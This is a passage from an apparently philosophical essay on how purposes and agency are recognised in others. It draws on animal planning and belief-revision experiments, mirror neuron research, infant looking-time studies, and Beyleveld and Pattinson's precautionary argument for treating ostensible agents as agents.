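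Daniel Povinelli, who studies ape cognition, told Science News that the apes may not have been thinking about the future. They had used the right tool before but had no experience with the other objects, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". They could also have learned to associate carrying the tool with getting grapes, because one had regularly followed the other. Most of them did not bring the tool consistently until halfway through the experiment, as we would expect if they were learning by association. In Mulcahy and Call's control test, where the tool would be of no use later, two of the four apes never brought it and the other two seldom did, so the apes were not carrying it for fun. But this does not explain why most of them took so long to start bringing it consistently.

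In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath tested five hand-raised ravens, four in each of two tasks. In one task a stone of the right size opened a box containing food, and in the other a person exchanged food for a token. Ravens do not habitually use tools and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so instinct is unlikely to explain success in these tasks. After training, each bird saw the box when it had no stone, or met the person when it had no token. An hour later, in a different place, it could choose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person came back after a delay. Kabadayi and Osvath paid particular attention to first trials, when the birds could not yet have learned from the test itself.

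The ravens chose the useful object this often:

| Condition | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17-hour delay | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15-minute delay, with a less valuable treat also on the tray | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Reward much closer in time and place, with the same treat on the tray | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

When the tray held no stone or token, the birds always took the treat, so they were giving up something they wanted when they chose one of these instead. All of them chose the useful object on their first trial in each task, and they later used it in six of these eight trials.

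However, the ravens had already had five training trials with the stone and 35 with the token. Johan Lind, in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), used computer simulations to argue that associative learning could produce both the raven and the ape results. If an object regularly leads to food, an animal can come to value the object itself. The animal may then pick up the object wherever it sees it, and even prefer it to a treat, without anticipating a later use.

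Kabadayi and Osvath's reply rests on the last two rows of the table. If the stone were valuable only in itself, the birds should have chosen it equally often whatever the delay, but they chose it more often when the reward was close. The reply is good but not decisive, because in the last condition the ravens walked past the box or the person on their way to the tray, and seeing either might have made the object more attractive. The experiments show that ravens and apes can get hold of something well before they can use it, but not whether the animals imagine using it.

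A stricter standard, the Bischof-Köhler test, requires an animal to prepare for a need it does not currently have. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which eight scrub-jays learned that one room provided breakfast and another did not. The jays had only powdered food at this stage, so they could not practise storing any. One evening, when the jays were already full, the researchers unexpectedly gave them food they could store. The jays put about 16 items in the room without breakfast and about five in the other. Training cannot easily explain this, but jays store food by nature, and critics of such studies suspect an adaptation that works only for storing food. The ravens' tasks avoid that criticism but required training.

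In *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use* (September 2026), Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues describe placing a log with food in its holes in the forest enclosures of 48 sanctuary bonobos, which were free to come and go. Of these bonobos, 28 arrived at least once carrying a tool or something suitable for making one, and they did this more often as the experiment went on. Zanutto and colleagues count this as planning. Some of it may be coincidence, because bonobos at this sanctuary often drag branches about, and the first animal in each group to arrive with suitable material did not make a tool from it. The increase over time is harder to attribute to chance.

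A being that plans well may still prepare for only one possible outcome. If someone drops a treat into a tube with two exits, four-year-old children put a hand under each. In the original study, two-year-olds and great apes covered one exit and tried to guess the right one. Hope, Dittakul and colleagues (2025), in *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?*, gave the problem to 12 elephants. Only one regularly covered both exits, in 89 of the 299 trials she had alone. An elephant has one trunk rather than two hands, so the results may reflect its body as much as its foresight.

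### Revising a belief

A being that acts on beliefs should change its behaviour when it gets good evidence that a belief is false, but not in response to just any new signal. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested this at a sanctuary in Uganda for *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*. They ran five experiments with groups of 15 to 23 chimpanzees, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds*.

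Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes the first two experiments. The researchers gave a chimpanzee a clue that food was in one of two boxes and let it choose, then gave it a clue pointing to the other box and let it choose again. In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattle and the strong clue was a view into the box through glass. In the second, the weak clue was traces of food and the strong clue was a rattle. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch boxes equally often whichever clue came first. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger and to stay when it was weaker. Since a rattle was the weaker clue in one experiment and the stronger in the other, they were not simply drawn to one kind of signal.

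A conference abstract, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), describes a subtler test with 22 chimpanzees. Each chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple glued to a screen or a fully transparent screen. The chimpanzees switched boxes more often after seeing the picture, although it gave them no direct evidence about the other box. The result was the same in a version with sounds, where a stone explained the rattle. In another experiment, a rival chose the other box. Chimpanzees changed their choice more often when the rival had evidence and they had none than when the positions were reversed. This last finding is the least secure because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.043).

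Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Consistent with this, Jones and Call (2024) found in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* that chimpanzees were more willing to swap their choice for a smaller, certain reward if they had not seen where the food went. But a being can respond correctly to the strength of evidence without thinking about it as evidence. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, a 2025 study of humans, warns that researchers often cannot tell whether children and animals are assessing their reasons or relying on associations.

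Young children also do poorly on some of these tests. In *Nonverbal Rationality?*, Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025) tested 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs with informants who indicated where a reward was. All three groups responded unselectively when informants proved unreliable. This is a reason not to treat belief revision as a minimum requirement for having purposes, since a two-year-old who wants a biscuit certainly has a purpose. The results don't prove that chimpanzees are more rational than toddlers, because the chimpanzees were given a different task.

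### Giving reasons

A chimpanzee that changes boxes has revised its belief about where the food is, but has not reconsidered whether to want the food. Someone who can say why she is doing something, and who drops her plan because of an objection, is treating her purpose as something that needs a justification. This behaviour is the best evidence of agency in Gewirth's sense, because his argument consists of judgments about what one's purposes require.

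Stating a reason does not by itself show that a being acts for purposes, since a parrot can repeat one. Sincere speakers can also be wrong about why they acted. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the right. Asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned the position. The shoppers could act for reasons, but the reasons they gave were not what had moved them. Giving reasons is therefore better evidence of a general capacity to act for reasons than of the purpose behind a particular act. It should not be a requirement, because infants and people who have lost their speech would fail it.

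### Clever Hans and the digger wasp

In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or was out of Hans's sight. Questioners unknowingly made tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw these movements.

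Pfungst's discovery showed that Hans lacked the arithmetical ability people had credited him with. But they were right to think that he wanted something, because his owner rewarded correct answers with food, and he may well have been tapping for a treat. To avoid crediting animals with abilities they lack, researchers now use experimenters who do not know the correct answer, or keep them out of sight.

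A famous story about a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* encouraged the opposite mistake. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, she does this forty times without changing her routine. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett both used the story to illustrate behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

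Fred Keijzer, in *The Sphex story* (2013), traced the wasp story back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre. Fabre reported a wasp that repeated her inspection some forty times, but he also reported wasps from another colony that dragged the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later writers repeated only the first observation. Keijzer's correction removes a popular reason for being sure that wasps have no purposes, though it does not prove that they have any. Even forty repetitions would be weak evidence about the rest of a wasp's behaviour, as the rats with lever-pressing habits show.

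### Whether useful prediction is enough

Dennett thought that describing something in terms of purposes was justified if it made the thing's behaviour predictable. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. From the design stance, they assume that the thing will work as designed, as when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, they assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Most people would predict a chess computer's moves this way.

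According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires. He accepted that some such descriptions are not worth giving. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is, for example, predicts nothing that physics does not. Outcome devaluation experiments can show where the strategy works. From the intentional stance, a rat that has gone off the pellets should press the lever less, and this prediction succeeds for a goal-directed rat but fails for one acting from habit.

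Successfully predicting a being's behaviour by attributing desires to it does not show that it is an agent in Gewirth's sense. A chess player can predict a program's moves by supposing that it wants to win, without believing that winning matters to the program. Dennett would deny that there is a further fact about what matters to it, beyond patterns in what it does. Even if he is right, Gewirth's argument applies only to beings that can judge, as Albert must, that they need freedom and well-being whatever their purposes are. A rat may act on its desire for a pellet, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it could make that judgment.

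Useful prediction is not necessary for agency either. An unresponsive patient does nothing that anyone can see, so assuming that she has beliefs and desires may yield no predictions at the bedside, but she could still be an agent.

In the table of six cases below, "cannot show" means that the being's body prevents it from displaying the behaviour, not that it failed a test. The unresponsive patient's entry for goal-directed choice refers to patients whose brain scans show them following commands; nobody has tested these patients by devaluing an outcome. The entries for the three-year-old take into account that slightly younger children struggle with the harder tests. The entries for the adult with a profound intellectual disability are the least certain, because abilities vary so much from person to person.

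| Case | Moves by itself | Varied means | Goal-directed choice | Plans for a future need | Revises beliefs on evidence | Gives reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-year-old | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | In part | Simple ones |
| Adult with a profound intellectual disability | Varies | Varies | Varies | Little or none | Little or none | No |
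| Unresponsive patient | Cannot show | Cannot show | Some, on a scan | Cannot show | Cannot show | Cannot show |
| Chimpanzee | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably, but disputed | Yes | No |
| Goldfish | Yes | In part | Unclear | No good evidence | No good evidence | No |

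## Whether recognising purposes depends on mirror neurons or on likeness

When Brenda sees Albert forcing her kitchen window, she can tell without running through a list of tests that he wants to get in. According to one hypothesis, she knows because her brain maps his movements onto movements she could make herself. If she pushed at a window like that, she would want to open it, so she takes him to want the same. Psychologists call this motor simulation. If this were the only way people could recognise purposes, they would have trouble recognising them in any being whose body worked very differently from theirs.

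People sympathise more with beings that resemble them, but they can recognise a being's purposes without sympathising with it. A man setting a rat trap, for example, knows what the rat wants and baits the trap accordingly.

### Mirror neurons in macaques

The simulation hypothesis owes much of its popularity to mirror neurons, nerve cells that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it perceives another performing it. Giacomo Rizzolatti's group in Parma found them while recording single cells in area F5 of the macaque premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements. According to the review *Dancing in Your Head*, the researchers had trained a monkey to take objects out of a box. When a researcher happened to make a gesture, cells in F5 fired as though the monkey had made it. Giuseppe di Pellegrino and colleagues published the finding in 1992, in *Understanding motor events*.

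In a larger study, *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (1996), Vittorio Gallese and colleagues recorded 532 F5 neurons in two macaques. They found 92 that responded both when the monkey performed an action and when it watched an experimenter perform a similar one. Seeing the hand or the food alone had no effect; the monkey had to see a hand acting on an object. *Mirror neurons 30 years later* (Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues, 2022) reports that the match between performed and observed actions was strict in about 30 percent of mirror neurons. A strictly matching cell might respond only to picking something up between finger and thumb, whether the monkey did this or saw it. In *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (1996), Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues proposed that animals use this motor representation to understand one another's actions.

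Some mirror neurons also respond to the sounds of actions. Kohler, Keysers and colleagues (2002), in *Hearing Sounds, Understanding Actions*, recorded 497 F5 neurons in three macaques. Sixty-three of them (13 percent) fired both when the monkey performed a hand action and when it heard the sound of that action. The most effective sound was a peanut breaking for 27 of these neurons and paper ripping for 21. Only five of 32 neurons tested with loud noises and animal calls responded, all weakly, so the cells were not simply reacting to anything startling.

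The researchers tested 33 neurons more closely with pairs of actions, which the monkey saw, heard or performed. In 22 of them, the same action in the pair produced the stronger response whether the monkey saw it or heard it. One of these neurons responded much more to someone breaking a peanut than to someone grasping a ring, even when the monkey could only hear the action. Such a cell is not just responding to the look of a moving hand. But it could respond to peanut-breaking in general without helping the monkey work out why anyone would break a peanut.

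### What the 13 percent measured

Kornai calls mirror neurons a "key enabler" of the human ability to recognise other agents, and cites Kohler and colleagues for the claim that about 13 percent of the monkey's ventral premotor cortex appears to have mirror functions. But Kohler and colleagues' figure is a share of the neurons they sampled in F5, one part of the ventral premotor cortex, and not a share of the cortex itself. It counts only neurons that respond to sound, so it leaves out mirror neurons that respond to sight alone and includes a few that had no significant response to sight.

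Other counts differ. Gallese's 92 neurons were 17 percent of those he and his colleagues recorded, and *Sensorimotor cortex as a critical component of an 'extended' mirror neuron system* gives a range of 10 to 20 percent for F5. A study by Konstantinos Chatzimichail and colleagues, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Scientists just settled a decades-old debate about the brain's mirror neurons*, found a much higher proportion. Of 433 premotor neurons in two macaques, 285, about two thirds, fired both when the monkey grasped an object and when it watched a person do so. But the 433 included only neurons that fired when the monkey itself moved. None of these percentages measures how much of a brain serves to recognise others, since a cell can respond to an action without contributing to the animal's understanding of it.

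Kornai also describes mirror neurons as hardwired in primates and birds, but this is disputed. Heyes and Catmur (2022), in *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, conclude that ordinary associative learning is important in producing them. A baby who watches her own hand close on a rattle sees the action as she performs it, and after many repetitions the sight alone may activate the cells that prepare the movement. Bonini and colleagues accept that experience tunes these cells but suspect that genes guide their development. They point to a genetic variant in monkeys that is linked to a lack, in one frontal area, of neurons that respond to others' actions, although associative learning is unimpaired. They consider the question open until someone records single neurons early in development.

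### Mirror responses in humans and songbirds

Researchers can seldom record single cells in people, so Marco Iacoboni and colleagues used functional MRI for *Cortical mechanisms of human imitation* (1999). Participants lifted a finger, either copying a finger that moved on a screen or responding to a mark that showed which finger to lift. Two regions, one in the left frontal lobe and one in the right parietal lobe, were active during both tasks but more active during copying. The frontal region is close to what many researchers consider the human counterpart of F5. However, MRI cannot pick out single cells, so a region that is active during both watching and moving might contain a separate set of cells for each.

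Roy Mukamel and colleagues came closer to the macaque experiments in *Single-neuron responses in humans during execution and observation of actions* (2010). They recorded 1,177 cells in 21 patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their epilepsy. The patients grasped objects and made facial expressions, and also watched other people do the same. Some cells responded to both doing and watching, including cells in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements, and in and around the hippocampus, which is better known for its role in memory. A few fired more when the patient acted and less when she watched, which might help the brain distinguish her own actions from other people's. The doctors had chosen where to put the electrodes for medical reasons, so the study did not cover the human counterpart of F5. In 2022 Bonini and colleagues still knew of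 no other study of single neurons in humans performing and watching such actions.

*Precise auditory-vocal mirroring in neurons for learned vocal communication* (2008), by Jonathan Prather and colleagues, describes neurons in swamp sparrows that fired at the same point in one of the bird's songs whether the bird was singing it or hearing it. Interfering with what the bird could hear of its own singing did not change the activity, so the neurons were not just responding to the bird's own voice. Bonini and colleagues connect these neurons with learning to sing by imitation. But a young sparrow could copy its neighbour's song without recognising the neighbour's purpose in singing.

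### Identifying an action and understanding its purpose

By 2013 researchers had attributed so many abilities to mirror neurons that Kilner and Lemon (2013), in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons*, set out to cut through the hyperbole. The psychologist Gregory Hickok had already published the best-known critique, *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding in Monkeys and Humans* (2009). He pointed out that F5 also contains neurons that respond when a monkey sees an object it can grasp. Researchers interpreted these neurons as preparing a grasp, not as the basis of the monkey's understanding of the object. Mirror neurons might similarly prepare a response to an action the monkey has already recognised in some other way.

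Hickok also drew on evidence from speech. If people understood speech by simulating the movements that produce it, damage to the ability to speak should badly impair understanding. But many patients who can barely speak after a stroke understand much of what they hear. According to Quanta Magazine's *Overexposure Distorted the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), he concluded that the data ruled out any strong form of the mirror neuron theory of speech perception. Heyes and Catmur find compelling evidence for a weaker form, in which the motor system helps people tell speech sounds apart in noisy conditions.

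Pierre Jacob and Marc Jeannerod had made a more general objection in *The motor theory of social cognition* (2005). They imagined that Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who share a body, both cut into someone with a scalpel, Jekyll to cure a patient and Hyde to enjoy a victim's pain. Their hands move in the same way, so an observer cannot tell by simulating the movement which of them is holding the scalpel. An experiment by Leonardo Fogassi and colleagues, also from 2005, partly answers this objection. Some mirror neurons in the macaque's parietal lobe responded differently when a person grasped food to eat it than when the person grasped it to put it in a container. But the container was in view only when the person was going to use it, so the monkey may have predicted the next action from whether the container was there rather than from the movement.

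Heyes and Catmur reviewed brain imaging, patient studies and brain stimulation experiments, and concluded that the areas containing mirror neurons help people distinguish actions, such as different types of grip, but not infer intentions. In a passage in the lecture slides *Motor Mindreading?*, they say that these areas represent the specific action of opening a particular bottle, not the general goal of opening.

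In *Mirror neuron brain regions contribute to identifying actions, but not intentions* (2022), Thompson, Bird and Catmur tested this division directly. They used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region associated with mirror neurons, while participants watched hand actions and identified either the action or the intention behind it. The pulses disrupted judgments of intention only to the extent that they disrupted identification of the action. When participants did the same task in a scanner, identifying actions produced widespread activity in mirror regions. Identifying intentions produced no independent activity in these regions, but it did in others that people use to think about what someone believes or wants.

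Bonini and colleagues also defend mirror neurons with evidence from damaged or disrupted brains. Patients with apraxia, who have trouble performing gestures, also tend to be worse at recognising familiar ones. In one experiment, stimulation over the hand area of the premotor cortex made healthy people worse at recognising mimed hand actions, while stimulation over the lip area had the same effect for mouth actions. Catmur replied that such data may show a contribution to perceiving actions, but not to understanding them in any deeper sense. This objection applies less easily to another experiment Bonini and colleagues cite, in which stimulation over part of the parietal lobe made people worse at using the details of a hand's movement to judge what the person intended. People reach for a bottle slightly differently to pour from it than to drink from it, and mirror regions may help observers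 notice the difference. That would help observers judge immediate intentions, but not tell apart different motives behind the same movement, as in the case of Jekyll and Hyde.

Their main reply, however, changes the hypothesis. They now propose that seeing an action prepares the observer for a suitable response, much as seeing a handle prepares her to grasp it, and not that mirroring matches the action one to one with her own plan for it, as they previously thought. They call this social affordance. Brenda might copy what Albert does, but she might also bar the window. The proposal fits their observation that many cells respond only to others' actions, and that cells which control movement are often less active when an animal watches. But if Brenda's brain is choosing a response to Albert, she needs some idea of what he is trying to do, and that idea need not have come from her ability to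 make the same movements.

Chatzimichail's 2026 study, the newest of these, gives some support to both sides. The monkeys grasped a sphere, a cylinder, a ring and a small cube, each of which required its own grip, and then watched a person do the same. Individual neurons rarely fired the same way during doing and watching, but the pattern across the whole population was partly the same. Jerjian, Sahani and Kraskov, in *Movement initiation and grasp representation in premotor and primary motor cortex mirror neurons* (2020), had also found that F5 represents a grasp similarly in both conditions. The activity recorded in the 2026 study matched the changing speed of the hand and the position of the wrist and fingers, so these neurons carry more than a general label such as "grasping". One of the researchers, Vassilis Raos, told Dolan that people may infer a goal from such details, but that the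 study does not establish what role the neurons play in understanding others. Each object always went with the same grip, so some neurons may also have been responding to the object.

### People born without arms, and robots

A more direct test of the simulation hypothesis is to see whether people who cannot simulate an action still understand it. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested people born with no arms or with severely shortened ones. They had never reached or grasped with a normal arm, so they should have had no motor plans for doing so. Over eight experiments, they perceived, predicted, interpreted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as other participants, despite some variation between individuals.

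A supporter of simulation can reply that these people map the action onto a different part of the body. In 2007 Valeria Gazzola and colleagues scanned two people born without hands or arms and found that watching hand actions activated the brain areas they used to move their feet. This mapping might explain how they understand that someone is picking up a cup. It explains less convincingly how they anticipate the path of an arm, since a leg bends differently. The reply also weakens the hypothesis, because an observer who can translate a hand's action into a foot's must already have identified what the hand is achieving.

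*Large-Scale Organization of the Hand Action Observation Network* (Vannuscorps, Wurm and colleagues, 2019) reports a functional MRI study in which the brain areas that respond to watching hand actions were intact in people born without upper limbs. These areas can therefore develop without experience of moving a hand. In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), people watched animations that showed a moving body only as points of light. Participants born without upper limbs recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions when the animations were degraded, but not when they were intact. Motor simulation seems to help people recognise actions they can hardly see, but to be unnecessary when they can see them well.

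Evidence about faces is less consistent. Bonini and colleagues report that children with Moebius syndrome, who are born unable to move their faces normally, process other people's expressions differently. But Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020) found that some people with the syndrome recognise expressions as efficiently as anyone else. Normal performance in even a few people is enough to show that recognising expressions does not require simulation. The difficulties some patients have could have other causes, such as the syndrome's effects on vision and social life.

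The mirror system also responds to things that have no purposes of their own. In *The anthropomorphic brain* (2007), Gazzola and colleagues first located the brain areas that participants used for their own hand actions, then showed them films of a person or an industrial robot handling objects. The areas responded strongly to both, with no significant difference. They did not respond when the robot kept repeating one action, which may explain why some earlier studies had found no response to robots. A robot arm can therefore activate the mirror system without looking much like a human arm, so bodily likeness matters less than the simulation hypothesis might suggest. It also means that the mirror response cannot be used to tell agents from machines.

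### Infants and their mittens

Infants cannot explain what they think someone is doing, so researchers measure how long they look. Babies lose interest in an event they have seen many times and look longer at one they find new or unexpected. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues used this method in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), named after Dennett's idea. One-year-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. The researchers then removed the barrier and showed the small circle sometimes jumping as before and sometimes going straight to the large one. Infants looked longer at the jump, although it was familiar, because it was now a roundabout route. Infants who had first seen the circle jump with nothing in its way showed no such preference.

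Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found something similar in five-month-olds, in *Can a self-propelled box have a goal?* (2005). Infants repeatedly watched a box move by itself to the same one of two objects. After the objects changed places, infants looked longer if the box went to the other object than if it went to the same one by a new route. They did not do this if the box had at first had only one object to approach, which suggests they were responding to its apparent choice. Neither a circle nor a box has hands, a face or any other part that an infant could match to her own body.

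Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Amy Needham's *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (2005) is the best evidence for the other side. Three-month-olds are bad at grasping, so the researchers gave them mittens that stuck to toys, and the infants spent a few minutes picking toys up. They then watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys. After the toys changed places, these infants looked longer when the person reached for the other toy than when the person reached for the same one. Infants who had not yet worn the mittens showed no such difference.

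The mittens helped, but infants may not need them. In 2011 Luo reported that three-month-olds with no special training attributed goals to a self-propelled box. In *Origins of the concepts cause, cost, and goal in prereaching infants* (2019), Shari Liu and colleagues tested 152 infants of the same age. When a person's hand changed an object by touching it, the infants looked longer if the hand had taken an unnecessarily long path. They did not look longer if a gap in space and time separated the action from its effect. Sticky mittens may draw an infant's attention to hands and to what hands can do, without giving her the idea of a goal.

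Brain recordings have not settled which explanation is right. The review *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* explains that researchers can't put electrodes into healthy babies' brains, so most studies look for a weakening of the mu rhythm in the EEG. The rhythm weakens when people move and when they watch others move, so it measures activity in the motor system but not what the infant understands.

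The animated circle reaches the same end by different means, like James's Romeo. Infants seem to use this kind of evidence of purpose before they can talk, and they apply it to things that look nothing like people. People can therefore recognise purposes without relying on likeness, but they can also see a purpose where there is none, as infants do with the circle, which has no goal.

### Sympathy and likeness

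Likeness has much more influence on whom people care about. For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019), Aurélien Miralles and colleagues showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of living things. They asked participants either whose feelings they could understand better, to measure empathy, or whose life they would save first, to measure compassion. Empathy scores fell the longer ago a species' ancestors had separated from ours, until they levelled off at a minimum for the most distant species. Compassion scores closely followed empathy scores. Miralles and colleagues suggest that related species share visible features with humans, such as facial features, which trigger responses people normally have to one another.

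*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, reports an online survey in which more than 2,000 people compared thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a frog, a robot, God and a man in a persistent vegetative state. Respondents saw two characters at a time and judged which was more capable of, for example, feeling pain, planning or remembering. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in their answers: experience, which includes hunger, fear and pleasure, and agency, which includes self-control, planning and thought. Respondents rated the baby high in experience and low in agency, and God the other way round. They were more willing to punish characters with agency and more reluctant to harm those with experience, a pattern close to the philosophers' distinction between agents and moral patients.

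The survey measured what people believe about these minds, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In a later study, *More dead than dead* (2011), Kurt Gray and colleagues found that people attributed less mental life to a man in a persistent vegetative state than to a man who had died. Some believed in an afterlife, and others may have pictured the dead man as he had been and thought of the patient as a body in a bed. Intuition is a poor guide for a doctor who has to decide whether such a patient might be conscious.

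People also rank other humans. Nour Kteily and colleagues (2015) showed Americans the familiar drawing of an ape-like figure gradually becoming an upright man, and asked them to place various groups along it. On average, participants placed Arabs and Muslims more than ten points below Americans on the 100-point scale. Those who rated Arabs lower also tended to support harsher treatment of them. In two small brain-imaging experiments from 2006, Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske showed students photographs of people from different social groups. A part of the prefrontal cortex that is usually active when people think about others was less active when the students saw homeless people and drug addicts. This only suggests that the students did not see these people as having minds, because the same region takes part in many kinds of thinking.

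The philosopher Kate Manne doubts that cruelty usually comes from failing to see others as human. People humiliate their enemies, punish them for disloyalty and force them to beg, which makes sense only if the victims can feel shame and understand what is happening. On her view, someone can fully recognise another person's humanity and hate him because he is a rival. The slaveholders who banned reading lessons fit this description. In such cases, dehumanising talk may serve as an excuse. In other cases, people may be too indifferent to notice what someone wants, as when commuters step around a homeless man.

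### Why likeness is a poor criterion

None of these findings implies that beings unlike us have weaker claims. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* Hume observed that people sympathise more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. But they judge the same character equally good in China and in England because they learn to correct for their own position, just as a traveller knows that a distant mountain is larger than it looks.

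Gewirth's argument gives agents a further reason to correct for likeness, since Albert could stop resembling Brenda and still be an agent. Sentience would not depend on resemblance either, because an injury hurts an animal whether or not anyone can read its face. Likeness also varies with the judge. If resembling the judge gave a being its moral status, a human would have high status when judged by a chimpanzee and almost none when judged by an octopus, and there would be no fact about which status she really had.

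Likeness can still be evidence of something that matters, such as pain. Chimpanzees have brains, nerves and hormones much like ours, so when one screams and holds its hand after touching a fire, it is reasonable to infer that it feels pain. This inference relies on the causes of pain, which an ape with an unappealing face would share. Unlikeness doesn't show that an animal feels no pain, because a different kind of nervous system might also produce it. The ancestors of octopuses separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, so octopuses should rank low on any scale based on relatedness, and sympathy alone would give little reason to test them for pain. But Robyn Crook reported in 2021 that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had felt the effects of an acid injection, and came to prefer one where a local anaesthetic had relieved them.

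In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams defended partiality towards humans. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. If a human agreed and helped them, Williams thought, we could fairly ask whose side he was on. Being human would then be a reason for humans to protect one another, much as being someone's brother is a reason to protect him. Even if Williams is right, this is an argument about loyalty. A man may save his brother before a stranger, but that doesn't mean the stranger has no purposes or that it would be all right to harm him.

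## Treating a being as an agent when its mind cannot be observed

Brenda can explain everything Albert does at her kitchen window by supposing that he wants her jewellery, but she cannot observe him wanting it. She knows her own purposes directly, but she has to infer other people's from what they do and say, and a mindless machine might conceivably do and say the same things. Philosophers call this the problem of other minds. Better tests of behaviour do not solve it, because they only give her more behaviour to interpret.

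Because other minds cannot be observed, Gewirth's principle could be left with nothing to apply to. Suppose Albert accepts the derivation and agrees that he must respect the freedom and well-being of every other agent, but says that, for all he knows, there are no other agents. Beyleveld and Pattinson (2000), in *Precautionary Reason as a Link to Moral Action*, take this sceptic seriously because he can deny that Brenda is an agent without contradicting himself, even though he cannot coherently deny that he is one.

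They first reply that Albert could hardly live by his view, since he would have to stop demanding anything of other people, claiming rights against them or arguing with them. They add that he would be irrational by everyday standards, and that his doubt, if it were a good one, would count equally against every other moral theory. These quick replies make his position unattractive, but they do not establish that he has any duty to Brenda.

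### The precautionary argument

The main reply concedes that Albert cannot find out whether Brenda has a mind, and compares the mistakes he might make about her.

| | Brenda is an agent | Brenda is not an agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Albert treats her as an agent** | He respects the rights she has. | He holds back from things he was free to do, but denies nobody's rights. |
| **Albert treats her as a non-agent** | He denies an agent her rights, which the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC) never permits. | He denies nobody's rights, but only by luck. |

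The argument then runs as follows:

1. The PGC binds Albert categorically, which means that it binds him whatever he happens to want.
2. He cannot know whether Brenda is an agent, because no observation could settle the matter.
3. If he wrongly treats her as an agent, he restricts himself for nothing. If he wrongly treats her as a non-agent, he violates the PGC.
4. Nothing can justify violating a categorical principle, so nothing can justify an avoidable risk of violating it. Beyleveld and Pattinson hold that taking such a risk is itself a violation.
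5. Albert can avoid the risk. Brenda behaves like an agent, so he can ask her permission, accept her refusal and hold her to her own duties.
6. He must therefore treat her as an agent and give no weight to the possibility that she is not one.

Beyleveld and Pattinson call a being like Brenda an ostensible agent, meaning that it shows the characteristics and behaviour expected of an agent, whatever its mind is really like.

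The fifth step stops the argument from covering everything, because people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. A brick might conceivably be an agent, but nobody has any idea what acting in its interests would involve, as Beyleveld and Pattinson point out in *Defending Moral Precaution as a Solution to the Problem of Other Minds*. Many animals fall between Brenda and the brick, because Albert can protect some of their interests but cannot fully treat them as agents.

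The argument requires Albert to treat Brenda as an agent, but he need not believe that she is one. Beyleveld and Pattinson regard "innocent until proven guilty" as the same kind of reasoning, and a judge who acquits a man for lack of proof need not think him innocent. When they write that the probability of an ostensible agent's being an agent "must be taken to be 1", they are telling Albert how to act, not claiming that his evidence makes him certain. He may go on wondering whether Brenda is an agent, as long as he stays out of her house.

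In a footnote to their later article, they extend the reasoning to the existence of the physical world. If Albert supposes that the world is a figment of his imagination, he will see no need to obey the PGC, and he will violate it if he is wrong. If he wrongly supposes that the world is real, he violates nothing. So he has to act as though it is real.

### The cost of treating a non-agent as an agent

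In the table, only Albert loses anything by treating a non-agent as an agent, because only he and Brenda are involved. Adding a third party changes the result. Suppose a firefighter can carry either a man or an android out of a burning house, and the android talks, plans and begs for help as convincingly as the man does. If she must treat both as agents, she has no reason to prefer the man and might as well toss a coin. If the android has no mind and wins the toss, the man dies even though nobody else had a claim to be rescued.

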